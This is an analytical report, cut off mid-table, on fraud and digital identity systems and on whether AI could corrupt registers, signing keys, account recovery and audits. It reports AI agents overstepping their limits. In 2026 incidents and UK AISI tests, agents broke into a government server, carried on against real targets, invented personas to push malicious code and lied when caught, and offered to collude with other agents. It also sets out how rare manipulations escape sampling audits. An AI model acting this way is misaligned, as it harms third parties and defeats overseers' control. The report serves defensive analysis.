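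When one route closes, some fraud moves to another. British banks now compare the name a customer types with the name on the receiving account, which can expose a criminal posing as the customer's solicitor. Losses from payments that victims meant for somebody else fell from over £210 million in 2020, more than half of authorised fraud losses, to £139 million in 2025, just under a quarter. Over the same period, losses from payments that reached the intended recipient, who was dishonest, more than doubled. A name check doesn't detect a dishonest investment adviser who gives the right name for his own account. The increase may not all be displacement, since different criminals may be behind it, and some of the investment and romance scams that banks recorded in 2025 had begun years earlier.

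In Singapore, growth in other scams only partly offset the fall in phone scams. Scams that began with a phone call fell by 49 per cent between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, and police observed scammers moving from phone lines to online platforms. E-commerce scams rose by 19 per cent, but the total number of scams fell by 14 per cent and losses fell by 18 per cent. Victims lost an average of about S$2,200 to e-commerce scams, compared with S$67,000 to scammers posing as officials, so they would lose much less if scammers switched from posing as officials to e-commerce scams.

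### Verified callers and payees

Defenders of digital identity can reply that these frauds succeed because only one side has to prove its identity. Banks check their customers, but customers have no way to check a caller who claims to be from their bank. Singapore has begun to change this. Major banks' apps now show a notice when the bank calls a customer, who can hang up if none appears. Government agencies send text messages under a single name, gov.sg, and the police report that none of the 360 million messages sent under it was a scam. This shows that the name is hard to forge, but it doesn't show how many people still believe messages without it.

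The same method could work between individuals. When Ruth calls her mother, her phone could sign a challenge from her mother's phone, just as it signs one from her bank when she logs in. A caller who had only cloned her voice could not sign it. Employers could make this work soonest, because they can give every employee a credential and reject any unsigned payment instruction. Families can't be so strict, because a fraudster using Ruth's voice can claim to have lost her phone and to be calling from a stranger's. To enforce the rule, her mother would have to refuse somebody who sounds exactly like her daughter in trouble.

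Identity checks on payees could cover more of the money lost. Singapore's codes of practice of August 2026 require designated platforms to verify that advertisers of financial services hold a licence. UK Finance wants the law to make online marketplaces verify their sellers. It has an interest in this, since British banks have to reimburse many victims and would like technology companies to share the cost. Its argument is still sound, because two-thirds of authorised fraud cases in Britain begin online, though they account for only a third of the losses. A verified seller can still cheat, but he would find it harder to start again under another name unless he could buy somebody else's credential.

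Verified calls would reduce privacy to some extent. A signature proves the caller's identity to the person who answers, which could deter a patient from ringing a clinic or an employee from ringing a journalist. If the phone also asked the issuer to confirm the credential each time, the issuer would collect a record of who calls whom. Taylor objects to any system that "phones home" in this way. Phones could avoid creating that record by checking signatures locally, as the European wallet does. Even then, once most calls were signed, people would have reason to distrust an anonymous one.

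Singapore and Sweden already use their digital identity systems to shut out people who help fraudsters. By the end of June 2026, Singapore had restricted 1,423 people who had let criminals use their bank accounts and 1,439 who had supplied phone lines. Since July, the authorities have also been able to stop such people from using Singpass to open accounts, register phone lines or set up companies. Swedish banks can exclude suspected fraudsters from BankID. These measures target the trade in real identities, which better deepfake detection cannot do. But some Singpass holders gave up their credentials because they were tricked. If calls and payments also required a valid credential, people would depend more on the identity system, and a mistaken restriction could leave a victim unable to phone her bank to dispute it.

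## Whether AI systems can reach the parts that decide identity

A misaligned AI can corrupt an identity system only if it can reach the parts that determine who people are. These include the register, the matching software, the issuer's signing key, and the procedures for changing a record or recovering an account. The AI might break in from outside, work through a supplier or a member of staff, or already have access because an agency installed it to check documents or answer appeals. AI agents broke into several real organisations in 2026, but nobody has reported one that altered an identity record or obtained an issuer's key.

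### Break-ins in 2026

On 19 June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was using internally to research medical spending got into an Australian government server. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, first failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then retrieved non-public files from a Medicare statistics portal run by the agency Services Australia. OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings and had created a small test file on the server.

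The agent needed no private account or password, so a stronger login would not have stopped it. The test file matters more for identity than the files it read, because an intruder who can only read a register can leak it but can't change who is listed. However, the portal publishes statistics and isn't used to establish anyone's identity. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached personal information or credentials, or had kept a way back in. OpenAI was reviewing its own agent, but Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also said there was no evidence of a broader compromise of the network, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

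In July, agents under test at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) targeted real people. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs of a hacking exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

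AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. The mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because other agents broke the rules even though they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI found no resulting harm, but it can't yet say how likely this behaviour is outside such tests, or when the agents identified their targets as real.

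Anthropic's figures suggest that such incidents are much rarer under tighter conditions. *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which a model had gained access to a real organisation. The models should have been in a sealed environment, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was real and carried on. A newer research prototype stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because AISI opened the internet on purpose, but they suggest that an agent's reach depends heavily on how much access its operators leave open.

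In all these cases, the agents seem to have been pursuing tasks that people had set them. That fits the narrow agent that breaks rules to reach its goal better than it fits an AI seeking lasting power. This still matters for identity systems, because an agent given an ordinary task such as "find out what this person is entitled to" could have a reason to get into a register.

### RepliBench and the bank's identity check

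An AI that can't break into an identity system might still pass its checks as a customer. Every model failed the imitation bank check in AISI's *RepliBench* tests of early 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a later rise in success from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent, but this doesn't show that any model has learned to pass that check. The rise covers only 11 of the 20 tasks, and AISI gives no separate score for the identity check. If the 11 tasks count equally, a model could fail the check every time and still score 91 per cent.

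Some indirect evidence suggests that AI systems are improving. In the third quarter of 2025, the best models did well at simplified tasks that involved obtaining money and computing power, the stage at which a bank or cloud provider would ask for identification. They did worse at copying themselves onto new computers and staying there.

In the July tests, GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with six internet services and got past four CAPTCHAs, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026). A CAPTCHA tests whether a visitor is human but doesn't establish who they are. The result is therefore a problem for websites that rely on puzzles to keep bots out, but it is little evidence that an agent could pass a check that compares a document with a register and a selfie with the document. An agent that passed such a check would gain only one account, not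 control over the check.

### AI that already works inside

Much of the AI that decides identity today is narrow. The models that UIDAI uses for liveness checks and deduplication, for example, score images of a finger, face or iris. They can be wrong, and people can tamper with them, but they can't plan or send messages, whereas a language-model agent can do both if its operator gives it the tools. An agent that handles appeals may be able to change a decision, and one that writes code may be able to change the software that makes all the decisions.

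Nobody seems to have published how many government schemes and verification companies use language models or agents for document checks, appeals, customer support or programming, or how many of them depend on the same few models. This is the largest gap in the evidence about access, because an AI that an agency has installed can reach the agency's systems without breaking in.

*Agentic AI Microservice Framework for Deepfake and Document Fraud Detection* (Kubam, 2024) describes what such an installation could look like. It is one independent researcher's proposal, not an account of a system that a bank uses. Separate programs look for deepfakes, read the identity document, check whether the applicant's details are consistent, and calculate a risk score. An AI "orchestrator" manages these programs, chooses which version of a model to run, repeats checks that fail, and sends unusual cases to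 a person. In Kubam's tests, the deepfake detector caught 91.3 per cent of fakes, and the whole process averaged 2.7 seconds.

Kubam argues that separate programs make the system more robust because one can fail without stopping the rest. That is a good defence against outages, but it doesn't prevent false answers. The orchestrator controls which detector examines an application and whether a person sees it, and it helps coordinate the audit log. It could therefore be a single point of compromise, because if somebody corrupted it, the system could approve false applications even though every detector still worked as designed.

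There is better evidence that developers are giving agents authority in finance, the industry that relies most on identity checks. AISI examined more than 1,000 publicly listed finance connectors, interfaces that let AI agents use outside tools. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new connectors let agents take actions such as transferring assets, instead of only reading data. AISI didn't check whether the connectors worked as their publishers claimed, and the list doesn't show whether any bank lets an agent decide if customers are who they claim to be.

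Agents may also create new work for identity systems. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes "identity binding", which ties an agent to a person or company, as the registration scheme in *Law at the Speed of AI* does. Other bodies would certify facts about the agent, such as which tools it can use, and withdraw the certificate if those facts stopped being true. To protect privacy, a trusted intermediary could keep the owner's name and reveal it only to authorised parties. But there could be far more agents than people, so certifiers would be tempted to automate the work, and AI systems would then decide which other AI systems to trust.

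### When several organisations use the same model

If an agency uses one copy of a language model to decide identity appeals and another copy to review the decisions, the second may catch random mistakes but is likely to share the first one's systematic faults. It might also cooperate with the first. During the July tests, AISI found that one agent had left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found these and used them. Those agents had the same goal, whereas a reviewer's job is to find fault with the first decision, so the agency's two copies would have less reason to cooperate. A different model or a person would still be a safer reviewer.

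A weakness in one AI model can affect otherwise unrelated companies that build on it. AISI reports that it found weaknesses in the safeguards of every AI system it had tested. If ten verification companies build on one model, a forged document that passes at one may pass at the other nine, which is the same common-cause failure that weakened the five-issuer arrangement.

A company can avoid depending on a model provider's servers by running an open model on its own computers. AISI's report put open models only four to eight months behind the best closed ones in 2025, so performance need not be much worse. The provider also could not change the model without the company's knowledge. But two companies that download the same open model still share its faults, and each has to protect its own copy from tampering.

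Other suppliers can also expose several organisations to the same mistake. Irregular, a private company, provided the test environment from which Anthropic's models reached the internet. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI later said its models had reached the internet in the same way when Irregular tested them. OpenAI and Anthropic are rivals with separate models and security teams, but similar mistakes in one contractor's test environments affected both. Banks that buy face matching from the same company take a similar risk. If one bank refuses a customer, she has no easy way of knowing why the next refuses her too.

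### Maintainers and staff

The attack on the open-source project is the best evidence so far that an AI could reach a system through the people who maintain it. Identity systems also use outside code, such as the European Commission's reference software for wallets.

Adler and colleagues imagined AI personas that would gradually win the trust of volunteer communities. The agent in AISI's test worked much faster, over at most four days in July. It created a second persona that posed as an independent reviewer and vouched for its code. When another GitHub user called the code malicious, the agent claimed to have made an innocent mistake and replaced the code with a new harmful version, according to iTnews. Two of the developers it targeted had no connection with the exercise.

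The attempt failed because people were suspicious. AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. AISI's account doesn't connect the project with identity software, and a government would probably review changes to a wallet more strictly. But wallet developers may also use small open-source components, which don't always have a second maintainer to check the first one's decisions.

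An AI could also try to persuade or bribe the staff who change identity records. AISI found that larger models and models trained to persuade were better at shifting people's political views, though they also made more false claims. That doesn't show they could persuade a help-desk worker to reset an account, because the worker has a procedure to follow and can end the call. Bribery may be easier. In Ahmedabad, operators allegedly lent out their equipment for a commission on each transaction. An AI with cryptocurrency could offer a similar commission, and the operator might never learn that the customer was an AI.

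### Keys in offline hardware

An issuer can protect its most important signing key by keeping it in a hardware security module with no network connection. This top key signs certificates for working keys, which sign people's credentials, so the issuer needs the top key only occasionally. It can make each use a ceremony in which several officials meet in a secure room, each unlocks part of the system, and witnesses check every step against a written script. Separation of duties also keeps any one person from acting alone in everyday work. For example, the programmer who writes an update can't approve it, and the manager who approves it can't install it.

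These are strong barriers to an AI. It can't enter the room, and breaking into a networked server doesn't give it an offline key. It would have to deceive or recruit several people at once, or tamper with what they are about to sign. The officials can reduce the risk of tampering by checking the content on a separate computer.

Working keys are more exposed because an issuer has to use them every day. An AI that controlled the software could order signatures without copying a key, as it could with the remote modules that can hold European users' keys.

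An issuer could reduce this risk by having people approve each new identity, but having them review everyday authentication would be impractical. Suppose a country of 59 million people, about as many as Italy, renews everybody's credential once every five years, and two officials spend five minutes each on every case. It would need about 1,100 full-time officials, which a state could afford. Reviewing Aadhaar's 100 million daily checks at 30 seconds each would take more than 100,000 people working eight hours every day.

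### Recent warnings about cryptography

Hardware can't protect a signing key if somebody can calculate it from the matching public key, which every relying party needs. Today's signature schemes rely on that calculation being too difficult, and so does the second of the two limits on AI that Adler and colleagues describe.

In late 2026, AI companies reported progress on some of the mathematics behind cryptography. Anthropic said its models had found a new theoretical method for attacking problems used in encryption, but that nobody could yet use it in practice (Arab News, *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*). On 2 December, the US National Security Agency and two other federal bodies warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak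 and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). They didn't name the affected systems (The Paypers, *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, 2026), so outsiders can't tell whether the discoveries affect the signatures that identity systems use.

In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) reports that experts said there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, though they still advised businesses to adopt new algorithms quickly. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had received a briefing, called the matter "a big deal" but said he couldn't give all the details. These statements don't show that an AI can forge credentials, but it would be unwise to design an identity system that can't change its algorithms.

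An issuer that replaces a weak signature scheme before anyone breaks it avoids most of the harm, because a forger can't log in to Ruth's account retroactively. Encrypted messages are more exposed, since spies can save them today and read them if they break the encryption later. To switch schemes, the issuer would have to replace its own keys, reissue credentials, and update the software of every relying party. Some people may also need new phones or smartcards that support the new algorithms. The United States, Britain and some other countries aim to complete their move to quantum-resistant encryption by the start of 2031, but AI or quantum computers could make attacks practical sooner.

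### Record updates and account recovery

An issuer can keep a rarely used key offline, but its staff and software need to change ordinary records all day because people move house, marry, lose their phones and ask for corrections. Offline keys and key ceremonies protect little of this work.

| Part of the system | Protection from offline keys and ceremonies | What an AI would still need to misuse it |
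|---|---|---|
| Issuer's top key | Strong | Several deceived or dishonest officials, or a break in the mathematics |
| Trusted list | Strong, if several people must sign each change | A false application that all of them accept |
| Everyday signing of credentials | Prevents copying of the key | Control of the issuing software |
| Changes to a person's record | Little | Authority to make updates, or a dishonest operator |
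| Account recovery | Little | Control of the person's recovery methods, or of the staff or software that can override them |
| Revocation | Little | Authority to cancel credentials |

The men in Ahmedabad allegedly took over a businessman's identity by changing his phone number, without using any of UIDAI's keys. An AI support agent could do the same to thousands of people in a day if an agency let it change numbers without approval. This could happen even with an aligned agent, if a fraudster deceived it. It is therefore much more plausible that AI systems could reach individual records than that they could reach the keys a whole system relies on.

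Separation of duties can help if agencies apply it to AI as well as to staff. For example, an AI support agent could prepare a change of phone number for a person with separate access to approve. The agency could also limit how many records one agent can change in an hour, so that a corrupted agent would affect dozens of people rather than a million before somebody intervened.

Chan and colleagues also recommend rollbacks, which undo an agent's actions, and oversight layers, which let people intervene. Both are useful even if only one agency adopts them, whereas IDs for agents work only if other organisations recognise them. With a rollback, an agency can restore the businessman's old phone number, but it can't take back the documents that a fraudster has already copied.

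Delaying any change of number would prevent more of the harm, but it would also cause trouble for honest people. If Ruth lost her phone and had to wait three days for a new number to work, she could be locked out of her bank for that long, unless branch staff were allowed to check her papers and let her in.

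## Whether quiet manipulation would be noticed

An AI that changed a phone number or altered a face matcher would gain little if somebody noticed and reversed it the same day. Quiet manipulation is dangerous because the system appears to work normally. People have made trusted systems give false answers before, and official inquiries record how long others took to find out. The known cases probably make detection look easier than it is, because manipulations that go unnoticed are never investigated.

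### False certificates from DigiNotar

When Ruth visits her bank's website, her browser checks a certificate, a signed statement that a particular key belongs to that site. Companies called certificate authorities issue these statements, and browsers generally accept a certificate from any authority they trust. DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, also issued certificates for government services. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), a report for the Dutch interior ministry, reconstructs DigiNotar's downfall.

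An intruder entered DigiNotar's outer network on 17 June 2011, reached its certificate-issuing servers on 1 July, and produced the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar kept its private keys in a hardware security module in a secure room, and staff needed smartcards to activate them. But once a key was active, the intruder could use it through the servers he controlled.

DigiNotar discovered the false certificates on 19 July, partly by luck. An automated test that compared issued certificates with back-office records had stopped working, and it showed a mismatch once it was running again. DigiNotar revoked the false certificates it knew about and believed by the end of July that it had contained the incident. ENISA's *Operation Black Tulip* points out that DigiNotar did not immediately tell its customers or the authorities.

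DigiNotar had missed a fraudulent certificate that covered Google's websites. In August somebody used it to impersonate Google to about 300,000 users, almost all of them in Iran, and may have read their email and collected their passwords. On 28 August a Gmail user wrote on a support forum that Chrome had blocked the site. Chrome did so because it ran an extra check on Google's certificates, in addition to verifying DigiNotar's signature.

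Hoogstraaten and colleagues identified 531 false certificates but could not be sure they had found them all. Most of the logs were on servers the intruder controlled, and he had tampered with them, so the absence of suspicious entries proved nothing. He could also have made certificates that matched genuine ones in everything except the key. On 1 September DigiNotar began to treat every certificate as revoked unless it was on a list of known valid ones. The Dutch government and most browser makers then stopped trusting DigiNotar, and the company was bankrupt within three weeks. The Dutch tax administration was still using some DigiNotar certificates in November, with extra precautions.

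### A stolen Microsoft key

In 2023 Storm-0558, a hacking group that several sources link to China, forged the tokens that Microsoft's email service accepts as proof that a user has logged in. It signed them with a stolen key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts. The official US inquiry, the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), found that a separate error made the service accept this key for business and government accounts too. The group could therefore open essentially any mailbox on Exchange Online. It broke into mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, and its victims included the US commerce secretary.

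The State Department noticed the intrusion on 15 June 2023, before Microsoft did and a month after the earliest known access. It had paid for a premium log that recorded access to mailboxes, and its analysts had written their own rule to flag unusual activity. The rule had raised false alarms before, and this activity could have been normal, but the analysts investigated. Few if any other victims had the log, and Microsoft couldn't supply past records to customers who had not paid for them. The intrusion may have begun earlier than anyone knows, because standard logs went back only 30 days.

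Microsoft cancelled the key on 24 June and had fixed the error by 3 July. By then, the group had been able to access some mailboxes for at least six weeks. Cancelling the key also made the victims easier to find, because no genuine system still used it and any token signed with it had to be false. DigiNotar's investigators could not identify false certificates this way, because genuine ones came from the same servers. An AI inside an issuer's software would create the same problem, because it would sign false credentials with the key that the issuer used every day.

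Nine months after the discovery, Microsoft had 46 hypotheses but still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. It had planned to retire the key in March 2021. But that year it stopped replacing keys of this type because the manual procedure had contributed to a major outage, and the key remained a single point of compromise.

### Estonia's identity cards

Researchers found the Estonian card flaw that Diehm and Royer cite before anyone was known to have abused it. The cards contained an Infineon chip that generated weak keys. With enough computing power, an attacker could calculate a card's private key from its public key, then log in or sign documents as the holder.

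An international team of researchers warned the Estonian authorities on 30 August 2017, nearly three years after the first flawed cards were issued. According to Postimees' *vulnerability discovered in spring kept quiet*, Austria had already written to say that it had cancelled certificates because of a security vulnerability, but Estonian officials at first decided that this didn't concern their cards. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) concluded that international warning systems were designed for incidents that had already done harm, and dealt poorly with a weakness that nobody was known to have exploited.

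In early November, Estonia suspended the certificates of 760,000 ID cards before most holders had updated them. Close to 5,000 services used the card, and most no longer had an acceptable face-to-face alternative. Holders could repair their cards from home because the chip also supported another type of key. Documents they had already signed remained credible. Cybernetica's *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case* explains that Estonian signatures carry a time-stamp that can prove someone signed before the flaw became known.

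Officials said there was no evidence that anyone had misused the flaw. This is only modestly reassuring, because an attacker who had calculated a private key would produce valid signatures. TechBeacon's *ROCA #fail* quotes the cryptographers Tanja Lange and Daniel J. Bernstein, whose "best guess" was that serious attackers had found the flaw years earlier and quietly exploited it. Even if Lange and Bernstein were right, the attackers may never have targeted an Estonian card, since at least a billion chips worldwide had the flaw.

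### Finding one decision in a million

The people who exposed these problems relied on something the attacker or manufacturer did not control, such as Chrome's extra check, the State Department's log or the researchers' own analysis. An agency could also check a random sample of identity decisions for manipulation, but rare alterations are very hard to find this way.

Suppose an AI alters 100 of the roughly 100 million checks that Aadhaar handles in a day, or one in a million. If auditors examine *n* decisions, the chance that they pick at least one altered decision is

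1 − (1 − 10^−6)^*n*.

If one decision in a million is manipulated, a random audit of 10,000 decisions has about a 1 per cent chance of including a manipulated one. For a 95 per cent chance, the audit would have to cover ln(0.05)/ln(1 − 10^−6), or about three million, decisions.

Each of those checks needs an independent record of the truth. Running the same software again, or relying on a swapped portrait in the register, could repeat the false answer. An auditor would have to reach the person without using the contact details in the register and ask whether she made the request. At 20 minutes per case, checking one day's three million decisions would take about 570 people a year.

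The audit would also produce false alarms, because people forget what they did and auditors make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one decision in 1,000, the three million checks would produce about 3,000 false alarms and three real alterations. The auditors would have to investigate every flagged decision as patiently as the State Department's analysts did.

Repeated audits help if the manipulation continues. At 10,000 checks a day, auditors would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the AI's alterations within 300 days. But if the AI altered only ten decisions a day, as in the earlier example of the face matcher, they would need more than eight years to have the same chance.

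Auditors can do much better by concentrating on the decisions most useful to an attacker. To invent people, for example, the AI has to enrol them. Suppose 200,000 adults enrol in a year and 40 of them don't exist. Auditors who tried to visit about 15,000 of the new enrolees would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the fakes. A large country could afford that every year. Changes to a trusted list or to senior officials' credentials are rare enough for auditors to check every one.

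| What auditors sample | Share altered | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| One day's authentications, 100 altered | 1 in 1 million | About 3 million |
| One day's authentications, 10 altered | 1 in 10 million | About 30 million |
| A year's 200,000 adult enrolments, 40 invented | 1 in 5,000 | About 15,000 |

Where a second set of records exists, computers can compare all of it, so manipulation can no longer escape notice just by being rare. DigiNotar's restored test worked this way. An identity issuer could compare every credential it signs with the list of approved applications. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends that cloud companies record each login token when they issue it and check that record when somebody uses the token. Google already does this as far as possible. The check would have stopped Storm-0558, which used tokens Microsoft had never issued.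 It would not stop an AI that put a false application through the normal approval process, because both sets of records would then match.

An agency could also have a second supplier's software repeat every face comparison. The two programs would often disagree about borderline cases, but a stranger whom the first program had been rigged to accept should get a very low score from the second. The agency would have to keep the images for longer, which would increase the harm from a leak. A swapped portrait would still fool both programs.

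Testing the matching software before installing it cannot guarantee that nobody has tampered with it. Theorists have proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no practical test of a machine-learning model's behaviour can detect certain kinds of tampering.

### A public log of credentials

After DigiNotar and similar failures, engineers at Google developed certificate transparency, a system of public logs that list the certificates authorities have issued. Nobody can alter or delete an old entry without leaving evidence. It works as follows:

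1. The authority sends each new certificate to a log.
2. The log's operator returns a signed promise to include it.
3. The website presents this promise with its certificate, and browsers such as Chrome reject certificates that lack one.
4. Website owners, or companies they hire, watch the logs for certificates they never requested.

The log combines its entries with a one-way hash function like the one in the European wallet. It hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single value, the root, remains. Changing any old entry would change the root. To prove that a certificate is among *N* entries, the operator supplies only about log₂ *N* hashes, or 31 for a log with 1.4 billion entries. Outside monitors compare the roots they receive to check whether the operator is showing different people different versions of the log.

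With such a log, Google could have found the false certificate soon after DigiNotar issued it, instead of hearing about it from a Gmail user weeks later. The log would not have prevented the attack entirely, because browsers would have accepted the certificate until somebody noticed the entry and had it revoked.

In an identity version, Italy would log every credential it issued, and banks would reject any credential that was not in the log. Elena's phone would regularly check the log for new entries about her. A thief with Italy's signing key could create a false credential in her name, but banks would reject it unless the thief logged it, and logging it would alert her.

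The log could not publish Elena's name, but it could file her entries under a label calculated from her national identity number. An ordinary hash would not hide the number, just as an unsalted one would not hide her date of birth, so the operator would calculate the label with a secret key and give Elena's phone and the bank a mathematical proof that the label was correct. Without that proof, a corrupt operator could file the false credential under a label that her phone never checked. Some messaging services already use logs of this kind to show that they have not swapped their users' encryption keys.

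Estonia's experience suggests that public records can expose an issuer's mistakes. Parsovs (2020), in *Estonian Electronic Identity Card*, found several flaws by analysing certificates from the country's public repository. The manufacturer had generated some private keys outside the chip, against the security rules. According to ID.ee's *The PBGB will replace nearly 12,500 ID-cards*, whoever generated such a key could use the holder's digital identity without the card or its PIN. Postimees' *New ID-card fault could have been intentional* reports that the problem affected more than 70,000 cards, and that the manufacturer denied wrongdoing. Officials knew of no misuse. The repair was slow, however, as about 12,500 of the cards were still in use even though officials had heard about the flaw in February of the previous year.

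Publishing the keys also carried a risk. During the 2017 emergency, anyone who obtained a public key could try to calculate the private one. Schneier (2017), in *Security Flaw in Estonian National ID Card*, quotes the head of the Estonian authority as saying it had restricted access to the public-key database to prevent illegal use. A log could publish only hashes of the keys, but then outside researchers couldn't check the keys for the kind of flaw Parsovs found.

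A log of issued credentials would not reveal every kind of manipulation. If an AI invents a person, no real person is watching for entries in that name, although auditors could choose people to visit from a complete list. The log would also have no entry for an official whose selfie the software wrongly rejected. If the log also recorded changes and cancellations, the businessman in Ahmedabad might have received an alert about his new phone number. Ghisi Devi, who has no linked phone, would need a relative or a public office to watch her record.

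### Auditing and unlinkability

Auditors want to connect decisions about the same person, while privacy designers try to make that impossible. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends that cloud companies link all the tokens that come from one login and show the links to customers, who can then follow an intruder's movements. Woodruff and colleagues include unlinkability among the concepts they used to build their list of risk factors for digital identity systems. Linking makes sense when a government department wants to trace who opened its mailboxes, but Elena has good reason to stop the state from tracing her casino visits.

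Checking each credential with the issuer would detect forgeries, but the system would then "phone home", as Taylor puts it, every time Elena used her wallet. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, outside services that rely on a cloud company's logins cannot make this check.

Designers can reduce the conflict by logging when an issuer creates a credential but not when its holder uses it. Elena's wallet could store the proof that her credential is in the log and send it to the bank, which would not need to contact the issuer. However, the proof would show the entry's position in the log, which companies could use to track her. To avoid this, the issuer could make a separate entry for each single-use copy, or her wallet could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the credential was in the log without revealing where. Neither method would let an auditor follow what happened after the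 credential was issued.

Elena's phone could also keep a private history of every credential she presented. If a bank claimed that she had opened an account, she could show that the history had no record of it. This would not prove that she hadn't opened the account, since she could have deleted the entry or used another device, but it would give an investigator somewhere to start.

Auditors could also recruit volunteers who agree to have all their transactions linked, then ask them whether the records are right. This would reveal a widespread fault without exposing anyone else's transactions. A panel of 10,000 people would probably miss an attack on a few chosen targets, and an AI that knew who the volunteers were could avoid tampering with their records.

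For serious investigations, the system could store encrypted links that two institutions, such as a court and a data protection authority, could only open together. Splitting the key would stop a single official from browsing people's records out of curiosity, though a later government could widen the grounds for opening the links. It would also be more useful for confirming a suspected manipulation than for discovering one, because investigators would first have to decide whose records to open.

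### Notices to users, second records and appeals

The affected person's own knowledge is often the best independent evidence of manipulation. People know whether they opened a bank account yesterday, and an automatic notice gives them a chance to object. Suppose an AI impersonates 100 real people, each with a 5 per cent chance of noticing and complaining. If their reactions are independent, the chance that at least one complains is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4 per cent. Manipulation that affects many real people is therefore likely to produce complaints, provided that the notices arrive and people believe them.

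Microsoft notified Storm-0558's victims by text message, email and pop-up, but some later told the FBI that they had ignored the notices as possible spam. Congressman Don Bacon thought an email asking him to change his password might be fraudulent. He changed the password without using the link, and learned only a month later, from the FBI, that someone had broken into his account. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends a distinctive alert that appears directly on the phone, like the "amber alerts" that American authorities send about abducted children. Such an alert would be harder to mistake for spam, but Apple and Google would have to deliver it.

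Whoever changes the contact details also redirects the notices, as happened in Ahmedabad, so an agency should also warn the old number and send letters about the most important changes. Even then, notices would work poorly against the AI in the earlier example, which enrolled 40 invented people and blocked one auditor. There would be no real people behind the 40 enrolments to complain, and the auditor would know that her login had failed but not why.

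A complaint also needs a second record to support it. The bank that supposedly opened Ruth's account should keep its own evidence of who applied, and the agency should store its logs where the identity software cannot alter them. A second copy adds little if one AI manages both the software and the logs. The logs also have to go back far enough, since nobody could reconstruct a year-long manipulation from only 30 days of logs. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends that cloud companies keep records of access to signing keys for as long as a key is in use and at least two years afterwards, and for ten years or more in some cases.

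A second way to log in can also help expose wrongful refusals. If one system repeatedly rejects Ruth and an independent one accepts her, she has evidence that the fault may not be hers. Schneier (2017), in *Lessons Learned from the Estonian National ID Security Flaw*, quotes a recommendation that Estonia depend less on one identity platform and encourage the use of several, though its main purpose was to keep services running.

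Someone with authority then has to examine that evidence. For the auditor whose selfie fails whenever she tries to open certain procurement files, one rejection would mean nothing. But even at Rajasthan's failure rate of 31 per cent, ten independent rejections in a row would happen only about one time in 120,000. The failures might not be independent, though, because a scratched camera can spoil every picture. A human reviewer could test that explanation by asking her to open other files with the same phone in the same light. If those attempts always succeeded, the camera would not be the cause.

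A help desk is unlikely to run that test if its staff are told to close cases quickly. The reviewer needs time, access to the logs and the power to restore the auditor's access based on outside evidence, such as her passport and confirmation from a colleague who knows her. The appeals office also needs to report unexplained cases to investigators who do not work for the agency or its software supplier. If it only resets her login, she may get her files back, but the exception that blocked her will remain in the software.

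## Identity rules adopted in haste under pressure from fraud

An appeals office, a second way to log in and a separate paper record help to expose a false identity decision. Governments can unintentionally weaken these safeguards when they make one check compulsory. Jain, Vance-Law and colleagues (2023) warned in *AI and Democracy's Digital Identity Crisis* that if AI tools disrupted democratic processes on a large scale, policymakers could react by adopting central identity systems without anticipating the risks.

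There is good evidence that AI can impersonate citizens. In a 2020 experiment, two researchers posing as constituents sent more than 30,000 emails to over 7,000 American state legislators. AI had written half of the emails and students the other half, and the AI's emails drew only 2 per cent fewer replies. A 2023 forecast of what governments would do about such impersonation can now be compared with what some of them have done.

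The danger develops in four steps:

1. *Losses rise.* Victims press the government to act.
2. *A check becomes compulsory.* The government introduces it before it has settled the legal basis, the appeals procedure or the technical standards.
3. *Alternatives close.* Offices and companies stop accepting other proof.
4. *Errors persist.* Somebody whom the system wrongly rejects has nothing else to show, and the government can't switch off a faulty system without stopping the services that depend on it.

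The third step can happen without anyone deciding on it. If a bank counter costs €100,000 a year and serves 10,000 people, that is €10 per person. Once 95 per cent of them use an app, the counter costs €200 for each of the remaining 500, and the manager has a good reason to close it.

Four recent rules show how far events have followed this pattern.

| Rule | Main official reason | What people can do without the biometric or digital check | Latest change |
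|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea: stricter checks for new phone lines | Criminals open lines with stolen identities | Bring a paper certificate issued the same day | Cabinet approved a legal basis on 1 December 2026 |
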